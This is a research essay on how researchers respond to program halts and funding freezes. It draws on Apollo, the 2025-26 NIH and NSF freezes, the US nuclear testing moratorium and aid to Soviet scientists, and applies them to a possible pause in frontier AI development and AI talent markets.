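The Space Review's *Protecting the space workforce*, an opinion article opposing cuts to a later Moon program, argues that many of the engineers who lost their jobs after Apollo would not risk rejoining the industry when it needed them again in the 1980s, and that companies partly made up the difference by recruiting overseas. The article offers no survey or hiring records, and says its stories of rocket engineers driving taxis may be apocryphal. The claim is plausible and resembles what Buck Jordan, who headed the Super Collider's outplacement centre, remembered of the physicists who left Texas. But by the 1980s many of the engineers would have been in their fifties or settled in other careers, so they could have turned down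 offers without holding a grudge.

The same article blames the Challenger accident in 1986 and the Hubble Space Telescope's faulty mirror partly on a lack of experienced staff. The presidential commission on Challenger instead blamed poor communication, rivalry between centres and a confusing chain of command. Marshall's official history takes a position between these, arguing that people looking for technical faults and individuals to blame in the 1980s overlooked how much the earlier cuts had changed the centre. Lucas thought that giving up the ability to build hardware had weakened Marshall. Lost experience probably contributed to some of NASA's later troubles, but nobody has measured how much.

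Such harm is hard to see while it builds up. Space Explored's *NASA can build what's next, but replacing decades of experience is harder* (2026) describes a report in which GAO found that recent staff cuts had affected 25 of NASA's 36 largest projects, though most remained on schedule and within budget. The auditors warned that the effects could grow if the shortages lasted.

### How far Apollo resembles a halt

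Apollo shrank after it had succeeded, so its workers could leave with the job done, as Debus expected many to. A frontier AI pause would interrupt researchers before they reached their goal. Those who believed the work would restart would have more reason to wait than Apollo's workers did, while the others would have more reason to finish it elsewhere.

NASA's managers also saw the drawdown coming. Marshall's executives were discussing lean years by mid-1966, and Debus gave Kennedy Space Center fourteen months' notice, which helped contractors find people other posts. But they didn't know how large the cuts would be. While NASA prepared its fiscal 1970 budget, the number of civil service posts to be abolished rose from 370 to 452, then 552, then 1,052. Levine blames the White House's budget office for turning a possible "orderly retreat" into something close to a rout. A government that repeatedly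 revised the length of an AI pause in the same way would probably lose people with each revision, even if it kept paying them.

The largest difference between Apollo and an AI pause is the job market. A Boeing manager recalled that engineers whose company lost a contract used to walk across the road to work for another, but said this had become impossible by 1968. Huntsville lost 11,000 space and defence jobs in four years, and by 1970 its unemployment was at a ten-year high. Most of these people, like the Super Collider's physicists, had much worse job prospects elsewhere than AI researchers have now. More AI researchers would therefore probably resign during a halt than Apollo's experience suggests.

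In another way it overstates the losses. Most of the fall from 433,000 to 126,000 happened because NASA stopped paying for the work, which a program with guaranteed salaries could avoid. The 145 scientists and engineers who left Marshall in early 1968 are a better guide, because they resigned rather than being laid off, in a town where another employer was hiring.

A state-backed AI program might have similar layoff rules. The European laboratory plans to start work in 2027, so if a halt came two years later, none of its researchers would have more than two years' service. Under rules like NASA's, the laboratory could have to dismiss the people it most needed for a restart among the first.

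## What do funding freezes do to laboratory staff who are told to wait?

Apollo's managers could usually warn people that cuts were coming, even when they misjudged how large the cuts would be. In a funding freeze, staff often get no warning and aren't told when the money will return. This makes a freeze the closest historical match to a pause of unknown length, although a freeze tends to stop both work and salaries, while a pause could stop the work and still pay staff.

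Most of the evidence comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, made over 64,000 awards a year before 2025 and supplied about 56% of universities' federal research money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026).

### How a stopped grant reaches the staff

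NIH pays grants to universities, and the scientist who heads each laboratory uses the money to employ people. A grant typically runs for four or five years, but before 2025 NIH usually committed the money one year at a time. It funded most projects for their full term, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it had "no legal obligation" to do so. A technician on a five-year project might therefore have less than a year of assured salary.

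When payments stop, the laboratory head's job is usually the safest, since universities generally pay professors at least partly from other sources. Postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), graduate students and technicians often depend entirely on grants. A university can cover their pay for a while with its own money, known as bridge funding, but this tends to be weak protection. Laboratory heads stop hiring, then let short contracts lapse, then lay people off. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, a review of environmental health research after 2025, lists hiring freezes, suspended graduate programs and withdrawn job offers among the results of prolonged instability.

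The University of Minnesota told staff that it had lost 72 federal research awards by late April 2025, directly affecting over 200 employees, or nearly three per award, the Minnesota Daily reported. Some laboratories protect a person by cutting the work. Scientific American's *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future* describes a researcher who pieced together support for a doctoral student but had to shorten the project.

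A second grant does much to protect laboratory staff when funding is delayed. In *Science, interrupted*, the economist Wei Yang Tham studied laboratories where an R01, NIH's standard research grant, expired and was renewed late. Employees became less likely to be paid from any grant if their laboratory had only one R01, but the drop was smaller or absent if it had several.

### What payroll and tax records show

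The best causal evidence on careers comes from a larger study of the same kind of delay, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers linked university payment records, which show who worked on which grant, to earnings and tax records to follow people after they left the laboratory or the university.

The study counts a grant as interrupted if its renewal left a gap of more than 30 days. The median interruption lasted 88 days. The comparison group is people in similar laboratories whose funding had no such gap. The main results cover laboratories with a single R01 grant.

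The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose the share of people without US work rose by four percentage points in the uninterrupted laboratories and by seven in the interrupted ones over the same period. The estimated effect of the delay would be the difference, three points. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the delay. That assumption could fail if, for example, delays were more common in laboratories already in decline.

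Tham and colleagues found that an interruption raised the probability of not working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies a usual rate of about 7.5%. In a group of 200 people, an interruption would raise the number not working in the United States from roughly 15 to 21.

The team looked for the extra people in the 2020 census, which should include anyone still living in the country, and about half appeared to have left the United States permanently. Those whom a delay pushed out of US work were also 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Few of them can have moved straight into a productive laboratory abroad, so the main effect seems to have been a loss to science rather than a gain for another country. However, publication records would miss anyone doing secret or commercial research, which most AI researchers would presumably move into.

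People who kept working in the United States also did worse, earning 20% less than colleagues with continuous funding. If companies had simply been hiring them away with better offers, their pay should have risen.

Postdocs and graduate students were more likely than faculty to leave the country and to stop publishing, and earnings fell most among these trainees and other non-faculty staff. Professors normally have a post to go back to when the grant resumes, but a postdoc may have only a few months left on a contract, and possibly a visa that depends on it.

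Three extra people in every hundred is a modest loss for one delay, and most staff in the interrupted laboratories remained in US employment. But the funding gaps were short and fairly ordinary, and they still accounted for about 5% of all the non-employment in the data. Laboratories also lose people who stay in US employment. In *Science, interrupted*, people in Tham's "postgraduate" category who worked in single-grant laboratories were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll a year after the expiry. The difference was six points for graduate students and five for research staff. Some of these people may have stayed in the laboratory on other money, but many had probably found work elsewhere in the United States.

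### The American freezes of 2025 and 2026

Those delays were a routine part of the grant system, but from early 2025 the Trump administration deliberately stopped payments on a much larger scale. It terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) that year, with about $3 billion still unspent, according to *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* in Science News. NIH had previously ended fewer than six grants midway in 13 years, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited by the Congressional Research Service.

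A freeze withholds payments on a grant that formally continues, while a termination ends the grant. Staff often could not tell which they were facing, because courts and agencies reversed so many terminations. These reversals also make the totals unstable. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,392 terminated NIH awards in April 2026, with $539 million unspent. Two months later, *NIH data updates* (Scott and Ross, 2026) added 110 frozen, 151 reinstated and 17 terminated awards to Grant Witness, a volunteer-run database that tracks the disruption.

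A federal court ordered the largest single restoration. On 16 June 2025 Judge William Young ruled a set of NIH terminations "void and illegal" and told the agency to restore about 900 grants, as Lee (2025) reported in *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal*. Six weeks later, a lawyer for the plaintiffs said at least 50 had still not been restored. By then the government had asked the Supreme Court to let it cancel the grants again, and in August the justices agreed, 5 to 4.

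Much of the money did come back. In March 2026, Grant Witness put the funding still lost at $518 million for NIH (*NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026*) and $693 million for NSF (*NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026*).

Congress helped too, largely rejecting the cuts the White House proposed for science agencies in fiscal 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). It also required the health department to notify Congress whenever it ended an award. But an appropriation does not reach a laboratory until the agency makes a grant. Between October and 20 March, NIH awarded 13,098 grants in fiscal 2024, 10,584 in fiscal 2025 and 8,350 in fiscal 2026, according to AAMC, the association of American medical schools. Riddle (2026), in *The Trump administration is finding new ways to withhold federal funding*, reported that the advocates who had celebrated the vote in Congress now accused the administration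 of holding the money back by other means.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told a House committee in April 2026 that the agency would spend its entire budget, as it had the year before. "Scientists that are listening, don't pay attention to the hype," he said (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). NIH did eventually spend the previous year's budget, although GAO had found in August 2025 that NIH's parent department was illegally withholding the agency's funds.

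But the money reached fewer people. NIH had begun paying more grants in full at the start, which spread its yearly budget over fewer projects. The success rate for research project grant applications fell from 19% to 13%, partly because more people applied. The new policy gives recipients several years of assured money, which is roughly what staff in a halted program would want, but it leaves other laboratories with nothing. Meanwhile, university administrators had to decide on admissions and hiring without knowing how much they would receive.

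### Plans to leave and records of leaving

Three quarters of the US researchers who answered a *Nature* poll in March 2025 were considering a move abroad, including 803 of the 1,030 postdocs and doctoral students (Scoles, 2026, *The U.S. is losing its scientists. These countries are cashing in*). People who were thinking of leaving may well have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures.

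Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists. The share who thought they would probably stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. The share expecting to stay in academia fell by 22 points, to barely half. Both comparisons rely on memory, and people who are upset now may remember having been more contented than they were. But these memory errors would have to be large to explain the whole drop.

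Figures on actual departures are harder to find. Ramakrishnan (2026) concluded in an Associated Press report, *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, that nobody could give a national figure. The closest available evidence is from the American Institute of Physics, which found that 2025 physics PhD graduates left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. Tighter visa rules could explain some of that. Some emigration is normal, as the title of *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) indicates, so a list of people who have left cannot by itself show that emigration has increased.

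Federal agencies keep much better records of their own employees. In 2025 they lost 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health, or 14% of the number employed a year earlier, according to a *Science* analysis quoted in beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. Most quit or retired, according to FlowingData's *10k fewer STEM PhDs employed by the federal government* (2026).

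The government was paying people to resign. Under its deferred resignation program, staff who agreed to leave kept their full salary until 30 September, or until the end of the year if they were eligible to retire. About 5,000 of the more than 15,000 people who left science agencies that year took the offer, according to Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. NSF lost over 30% of its staff and NIH about 20%. Because of a hiring freeze, new employees made up no more than 2% of any of these agencies' workforces.

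A headcount can be misleading while people who have decided to leave are still being paid. Data up to December 2025 showed a 12% fall in NASA's headcount. When the government added the January figures, the fall became 24%, and deferred resignations made up 95% of the additional departures. Thousands of people had apparently decided to leave months before they were removed from the count. Managers of a halted AI program that guaranteed salaries could likewise mistake a full payroll for proof that staff intended to stay.

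### What foreign recruiters achieved

Several Western governments saw an opportunity to recruit American scientists and offered them money to move. Western countries had once paid former Soviet weapons scientists partly so that they would stay at home. Canada committed more than $1 billion to attracting foreign researchers and bringing Canadians back. The European Union put hundreds of millions into its own programs, including Choose Europe for Science, and Scoles counted another 100 national and regional schemes. In April 2025, France's national research centre began Choose CNRS, which recruited the particle physicist Kenneth Long.

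The number of people these schemes hired is much less clear. *Existential dread* (2026), a study of physicists' views on the funding changes, cites a news report that puts the figure for France at "dozens". A business coalition found that more than half of US states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programs, which could mean as few as 26 people. The online database Scientists Leaving USA names people who went to Canada, Europe and China, such as the chemist Jianguo Mei, who left Purdue University for Zhejiang University, but it does not estimate a total. Canada and China do not seem to have published a count of American scientists hired through their schemes that could be compared with the money spent.

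These programs have probably moved only hundreds of people so far. They are small compared with the American research system, and Ramakrishnan points out that Europe could not accommodate every American scientist even if every country welcomed them.

Even a few departures can matter if the right people leave. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities said almost any university's head of research could name one or two top faculty members who had left. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Berkeley in 2026 to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His reasons may have been unrelated to the freezes, but a move like his would worry a government during an AI pause. A recruiter trying to weaken a halted AI program would need perhaps a few dozen people, about as many as France attracted.

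### Is it the missing money or the uncertainty?

Lost pay and uncertainty are hard to separate, because a person whose pay stops usually doesn't know when it will resume. But uncertainty should also matter by itself. At the invented salary used earlier, $25,000 a month, a freeze that is certain to last three months costs a researcher $75,000. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will last a year instead, the expected cost rises to about $131,000, even though three months is still the most likely length. Someone with a mortgage may care less about the average than about whether they could get through a full year without pay.

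The results for laboratories with several grants suggest that pay matters. Their staff also faced a late renewal, but another grant could cover their salaries, and far fewer of them dropped off the payroll. That is encouraging for a program that could guarantee salaries through a halt. But a second grant also makes the laboratory's future more secure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

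Other cases suggest that people leave over doubts about the future even when their own funding has not stopped. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist in California, saw colleagues' grants postponed or cancelled and worried about her own. She also worried about gun violence and her daughter's safety at school. She moved to Helsinki, where a Finnish scheme guaranteed her about $3 million in funding over five years. The biologists James Letts and Maria Maldonado had to lay off a staff scientist while they waited for stalled funding, and then left for Australia. In both cases the rival offer was attractive largely because it was certain.

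*The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026) found a similar distinction. Asked about a delay in NASA's main research grant competition, 57% of respondents reported no effect on their current career or gave a neutral answer, but 89% thought delayed funding had affected their future careers. The two questions covered different funding and the answers are self-reported, so the contrast is only suggestive. Azoulay and colleagues ran their survey in the spring of 2025, weeks into the disruption, when many respondents had presumably not yet lost money. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), these researchers also link the pessimism they found to uncertainty about policy.

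On this evidence, lost pay probably explains most of the early departures among junior staff, who have little choice once a contract ends. Doubt about the next several years seems to matter more to established scientists, who can afford to wait but can also find work elsewhere. A state-backed AI program might prevent most of the departures caused by lost pay by continuing to pay everyone. It would still face departures caused by doubt about the future, possibly among trainees too, since a junior AI researcher has far better outside prospects than a biology postdoc.

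The length of a halt must also matter, but these studies give little idea of how much. Damage after a median gap of 88 days shows that harm starts early, but it isn't enough to estimate what would happen after a year.

### When the money comes back

Renewed funding brings back some of the workforce. *Science, interrupted* found that the gap between interrupted and uninterrupted laboratories in people's chance of being on a grant payroll gradually narrowed, though this may partly be because people in the uninterrupted laboratories also moved on in time. After a year, a gap of 13 points remained among postgraduates, which suggests that a restart came too late for many of them. Those who had left the country for good were presumably the hardest to recover.

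Restored grants did not always include money for the lost months. Tara McKay, who studies the health of older adults at Vanderbilt University, lost a grant on 28 February 2025 and regained it in July. Her notice listed the amount due as $0 because the budget year had ended on 30 June. She had spent the four months before that date winding up the study at her own expense, and Vanderbilt would not bill the government for that time because she was supposed to have stopped work. A program that wants people to wait would need to decide in advance whether to pay them for it.

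Laboratory heads who did get money were wary of hiring. Annelise Mennicke, who studies sexual violence at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told Lee that she would have to warn new students how precarious the funding was. Juan Vazquez, a biologist about to start a laboratory at Penn State, had planned to recruit a full team at once but felt able to promise only one or two years of pay. He had plenty of applicants, and many were more experienced than he had been when he was looking for a job. When a field has more scientists than jobs, a laboratory can often replace the people it lost, though the new hires will have to learn its methods. An AI program that restarted while its rivals were hiring would have much more trouble replacing people.

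Federal employees had a similar experience. The administration fired probationary staff in early 2025, and courts or agencies reinstated some of them. Some of those reinstated were dismissed and brought back several times. Others spent months on leave and returned to work as late as December. There seems to be no count of how many had found other jobs by then.

Fear of another freeze also changed what scientists did with the money. Vazquez, who had fewer than 100 bats, considered analysing those instead of collecting the 200 he wanted from more interesting places. Rachel Brewster, who studies how zebrafish cope with low oxygen at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, planned to pay outside laboratories to develop specimens and to stock up on equipment. She had to spend the money quickly and could not use it for students' salaries.

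## Did new work or outside grants keep weapons scientists when their programs stopped?

When weapons scientists leave their laboratories, the country loses their skills and has more reason to fear what they will do next than when biologists leave because of a funding freeze. In the early 1990s the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union collapsed, and thousands of people who knew how to build weapons of mass destruction suddenly had much less to do. The US government gave its own specialists a large new research program, while foreign governments and private donors offered grants to those in the former Soviet Union.

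### The halt in nuclear testing

Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, worked in the same cycle for decades. Designers proposed a device, their colleagues built it and exploded it under the Nevada desert, and the results fed into the next design. A single test could take several years to prepare, occupy hundreds of people and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos. Congress voted in 1992 to suspend testing, and the last explosion, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September that year, while equipment for unfinished tests still hung over the desert.

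The government renewed the moratorium indefinitely in 1995, but under a 1994 policy review the Energy Department still had to be ready to resume testing and to design new weapons if necessary. The halt stopped the main work, but most salaries continued, unlike in a funding freeze. A state-backed AI pause might do the same.

The first years went badly for Los Alamos and Livermore. Los Alamos cut its workforce by a fifth between 1993 and 1995, from about 15,600 to under 12,500. Chick Keller, a geophysicist at the laboratory, remembered people telling each other that they would never sell their houses. Physics Today reported in 1995 that Livermore's budget had fallen by about 12% since the end of the Cold War, to roughly $860 million, and that the laboratory employed about 7,300 people. An official review had just recommended moving some of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. Livermore's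 director, Bruce Tarter, was preparing a policy that would base any layoffs more on skills than on seniority. This would have avoided the kind of seniority rules that put NASA's younger engineers at risk in 1968.

### Replacing tests with simulation

The Energy Department replaced nuclear testing with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which aimed to keep existing weapons safe and reliable. Staff inspected weapons for signs of ageing, such as corrosion or decaying explosives. They used computer models to estimate whether a change in a weapon would affect its explosion, and checked the models against old test data and non-nuclear experiments. Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed each other's conclusions, and factories made replacement parts. Every year the laboratories had to certify that all seven types of weapon in the arsenal would still work. The plan assumed funding of about $4.5 billion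 a year for ten years, according to the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), usually called the Chiles Commission.

The modelling was hard enough to interest good physicists. The programs that simulate an explosion, which designers call codes, could run to a million lines and still leave out important physics. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, designers in the testing era considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy came within 25% of it, and they adjusted the code afterwards to fit. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers could accept that while they could still run tests. Once testing stopped, they had to understand the physics much better, and the department paid for new computers and experimental facilities to help them. This work was more substantial than the "paper studies" that occupied some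 aerospace engineers after Apollo.

Not everyone accepted stewardship as a substitute for their old work. Some of the people McNamara met joked that they had become dinosaurs. A senior engineer, whose office was full of mementos from twenty years of tests, found it hard to attract recruits with the promise of challenging work. Stewardship probably suited physicists better than engineers, who no longer had new weapons to design, or technicians, who might rarely use some of their techniques.

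### What the Chiles Commission found

Congress created the commission to find out how the weapons program could recruit and keep experts without nuclear testing. Its members held about 75 discussion groups with more than 1,000 workers and sent a questionnaire to 10,700, of whom 5,733 replied. Respondents consistently named job security as one of their three most important concerns, along with challenging work and benefits. Many of the workers the commissioners met doubted the country's long-term commitment to nuclear weapons, despite repeated assurances from national leaders. They also doubted that their site would stay open or that the job cuts had ended.

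The program's eight sites had cut about 23% of their total workforce since 1993, mostly by encouraging early retirement and hiring very few people. From 1993 to 1996 Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The sites wanted to shrink, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people would have stayed if managers had tried to keep them.

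The shortage of nuclear designers was more urgent. Over 60% of those at the two design laboratories were between 50 and 65, and a new designer needed at least five years working beside an experienced one. The commission feared that the veterans would be too few, or too busy, to teach everyone once hiring picked up. The laboratories also struggled to recruit. At universities where they had once recruited, engineering and computing students often didn't know about the laboratories or thought they offered little chance to design anything. New staff could spend long periods on unrelated work while they waited for security clearances.

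The commission did not consider the program to be in crisis. It recommended that Congress commit money for several years at a time and that the contractors running the sites have more freedom to set pay. It also proposed a small reserve, like the military's, of former weapons workers who could return at short notice. The commission found no plan for recalling trained people, even those who had only moved to other work at the same site. An AI program that reassigned its researchers during a pause would need such a plan just as much, and preparing one should cost little.

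The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety in the weapons program, had warned officials earlier, issuing a recommendation on keeping access to weapons expertise in December 1993. The U.S. Department of Energy's implementation plan is dated February 1996, according to the department's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*. By then Los Alamos had made its largest cuts. As with the Super Collider, the government's planning lagged behind staff departures.

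Later assessments were mixed. The Foster Panel (2001), which reviewed the nuclear arsenal for Congress, reported "deep morale and personnel problems". GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) judged the contractors' efforts to recruit and retain critical staff generally effective. Conditions may have improved in between, but the panel, whose members included a former director of Los Alamos, may also have applied a higher standard.

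### Does design skill survive without practice?

A program could keep all its designers on the payroll and still lose the ability to design weapons. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" because building them depends partly on tacit knowledge, which disappears if the people who have it die without training successors. Later generations would then have to recreate that knowledge through a process much like the original invention.

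The argument draws on interviews at Los Alamos and Livermore, where designers said that a newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found it impossible. One designer estimated that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another put the number at about seventy.

Early nuclear weapons programs provide some evidence that documents can't fully replace experience. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But they also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. Livermore's first two bombs failed in 1953 even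 though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but the laboratory had deliberately tried a new material instead of copying a working design.

The longer version of the argument in *Knowing Machines* concedes that designers had a motive to exaggerate the need for experience, because their testimony about it had helped the laboratories resist a test ban. It also concedes that the first tests of other nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, mostly without help from anyone who had built a bomb before, and that crude weapons tolerate more error than the compact modern ones American designers worked on. The argument is therefore strongest for technology close to the limit of what is possible, which probably includes frontier AI training.

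When McNamara replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi, nearly fifteen years into the halt, many of the most experienced designers had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal. Congress was even considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without a test. To explain this, McNamara argues that expertise depends on a community with a shared identity and purpose, and that Los Alamos had kept its community going by finding another way to earn the government's trust.

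This is persuasive about the institution but less so about the designers' skill. A government can trust its designers' judgement when that judgement is wrong, and only a test could have shown whether it was. One senior designer worried that tests had once shown who was competent, and he did not know what would certify the next generation. Scheber and Harvey note that over two decades, reviews repeatedly found the United States poorly prepared to design and produce new warheads. Stewardship seems to have kept enough people to look after old weapons, but that work gave them little practice in designing new ones.

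Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the halt. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A government that stopped AI development because it thought the technology too dangerous might also accept losing some skill, at least if its rivals were losing theirs.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

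In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had more than a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, public funding for science almost disappeared, and some researchers earned as little as $7 a month. Western officials feared that impoverished weapons experts would sell their skills to hostile states, especially Iran and North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association.

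The International Science and Technology Center offered weapons scientists another source of income. Governments established it in Moscow in 1992, and its members came to include the European Union and twelve countries, seven of them former Soviet republics, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Scientists at a weapons institute proposed civilian research projects, member governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the participants for their work. A specialist could earn a living this way without moving abroad or even changing employer.

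It is hard to know how many scientists would have left without new work or grants. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Nobody knew how many others had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

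Weapons knowledge could also spread abroad while the scientists stayed. Parrish and Robinson (2000) reported that by the late 1990s the concern had partly shifted to foreigners who came to former Soviet institutes to study weapons-related technology. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a training program for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. A grant that keeps an expert at home does nothing to stop foreigners from learning there, and might make it easier by keeping the institute open.

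### What $500 did for Soviet scientists

The best evidence on whether small payments can keep scientists comes from researchers most of whom did not work on weapons. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for science in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began by giving more than 26,000 basic researchers $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed at least three papers published in leading journals since 1988. They also had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on their research, though the foundation could hardly check this.

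*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) used the publication rule to estimate the effect of the grants. A physicist with papers from 1988, 1990 and 1992 was eligible, but one with papers from 1987, 1990 and 1992 was not. The two should otherwise have been similar. The study compared the later publications and addresses of scientists just above and just below this cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity.

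Many eligible scientists never applied, so qualifying raised the chance of getting a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli divided the difference between the groups by 0.15 to estimate the grant's effect on those who received it because they qualified. By this calculation, the grant raised the chance of still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50%. It also added 1.9 papers per person between 1994 and 1997, when those who narrowly missed out published an average of 1.7. The published version, Ganguli (2017), counts over 28,000 recipients and likewise found that the grants more than doubled publications and had lasting effects.

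Forty points is a surprisingly large effect for one payment of $500. It implies a difference of only about six points between the groups, which the calculation multiplies by nearly seven, along with any error. The study also counted people as having left science if they stopped publishing in the journals it covered, even if they had moved into secret work. But when Ganguli repeated the comparison with an invented qualifying period ten years earlier, no gap in publications appeared afterwards. The study is therefore better evidence that the payment kept people in science than of how many it kept.

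The grant's effect also depended on a scientist's other options. Outside Moscow, where other jobs and funding were scarce, the grant kept scientists in science. In Moscow, it had no clear effect on whether they stayed in science, but it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among those who did stay.

The foundation gave a second grant, of $1,000, to the research teams of the scientists with the strongest publication records, but this one seems to have made the team leaders more likely to move abroad. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive long enough to attract foreign offers. Keeping halted researchers busy with work they can publish would probably have some of the same effect.

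The scientists foreign laboratories most wanted also differed from those who barely qualified for a $500 grant. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, which used data on over 15,000 Russian scientists, found that emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

### Would they have worked for hostile states?

Evidence on weapons scientists comes mainly from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whose knowledge might be useful to a weapons program. Deborah Ball, an analyst at Livermore, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber conducted it in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Ball and Gerber found in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* that scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

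Considering a job in North Korea is very different from taking one, although some scientists who would have gone may not have admitted it to an interviewer. The comparison between grant holders and others is also weaker evidence than Ganguli's, because scientists who sought Western grants may have already preferred the West. Even so, a strikingly large number were still open to working in North Korea after a decade of aid.

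Few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for new nuclear states. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where those states found their staff if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons designers. Grants may help explain why so few were apparently recruited, but so may family, language, patriotism or the Russian security services, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these factors.

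### The complaint that grants subsidised weapons work

Money for civilian projects also helped weapons institutes survive. A critic of the Moscow centre told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that it had probably cancelled out any benefit by supporting institutes that still worked on weapons. A grant that covers part of a scientist's pay leaves the institute with more money for other work, and the scientist may still work on missiles for the rest of the week.

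In the same story, defenders of the aid replied that Russia's military institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with Iran's or North Korea's, a judgement that looks much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also said the centre had built a civilian research community almost from nothing in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. Even if both claims are true, the critic could still be right, because the centre may have created new civilian research while also keeping weapons teams together.

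If a grant kept a Russian weapons team together, a donor who wanted Russia to have fewer weapons would see waste, but a government trying to preserve a team through a halt would see a success. Similarly, if a laboratory kept its capabilities researchers together on safety projects during a coordinated AI pause, its rivals might suspect that it was preparing for a fast restart.

### Why the American and Soviet cases differ

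American weapons scientists who kept their jobs were still paid, so their laboratories struggled instead to compete with private employers, and federal limits on contractors' pay made this harder. Soviet scientists had lost almost all their income, and a $500 grant could be enough to keep someone in research. The first 26,000 grants cost about $13 million. At the hypothetical salary of $300,000 used earlier, the same money would pay 43 AI researchers for a year.

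Stewardship also offered better work than most grants could. It gave weapons scientists powerful computers and a difficult problem that only they were qualified to solve, while the Moscow centre, by design, asked its recipients to set their specialised knowledge aside. Stewardship had a ten-year budget plan, though Congress still voted on the money annually. The first Soros grant was a single payment, and the centre funded one project at a time. Scientists who were unsure about the future of their institute would have had good reason to keep considering other offers.

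American weapons designers could resign at any time, but the law still required them to keep what they knew secret. Soviet scientists had rarely been allowed to travel abroad, and those restrictions loosened at about the time their pay collapsed.

The lack of a legal competitor may have done more than any of this to keep American designers in place. A designer bored with stewardship in 1998 could easily find a well-paid job in computing, but could not design warheads for another company. If only one AI program stopped, its researchers could go on training frontier models for a rival.

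## How easily could AI researchers leave, and would they want to?

Unlike a weapons designer, an AI researcher who resigns in late 2026 can choose among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of smaller laboratories. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that they all hire from the same small pool. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that Meta has offered packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. Most researchers will never get an offer like that, but a halted program would particularly want to keep the few who might.

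### Moves between laboratories

Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up, Character.ai. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In June 2026 he left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him.

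Start-ups lose people too. Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said the role was taking a toll on her health, and days later there were reports that she was returning to OpenAI. Young laboratories can offer founding teams shares that could be worth billions, but Fortune (2026) noted that they cannot afford to match established companies' cash pay for many employees.

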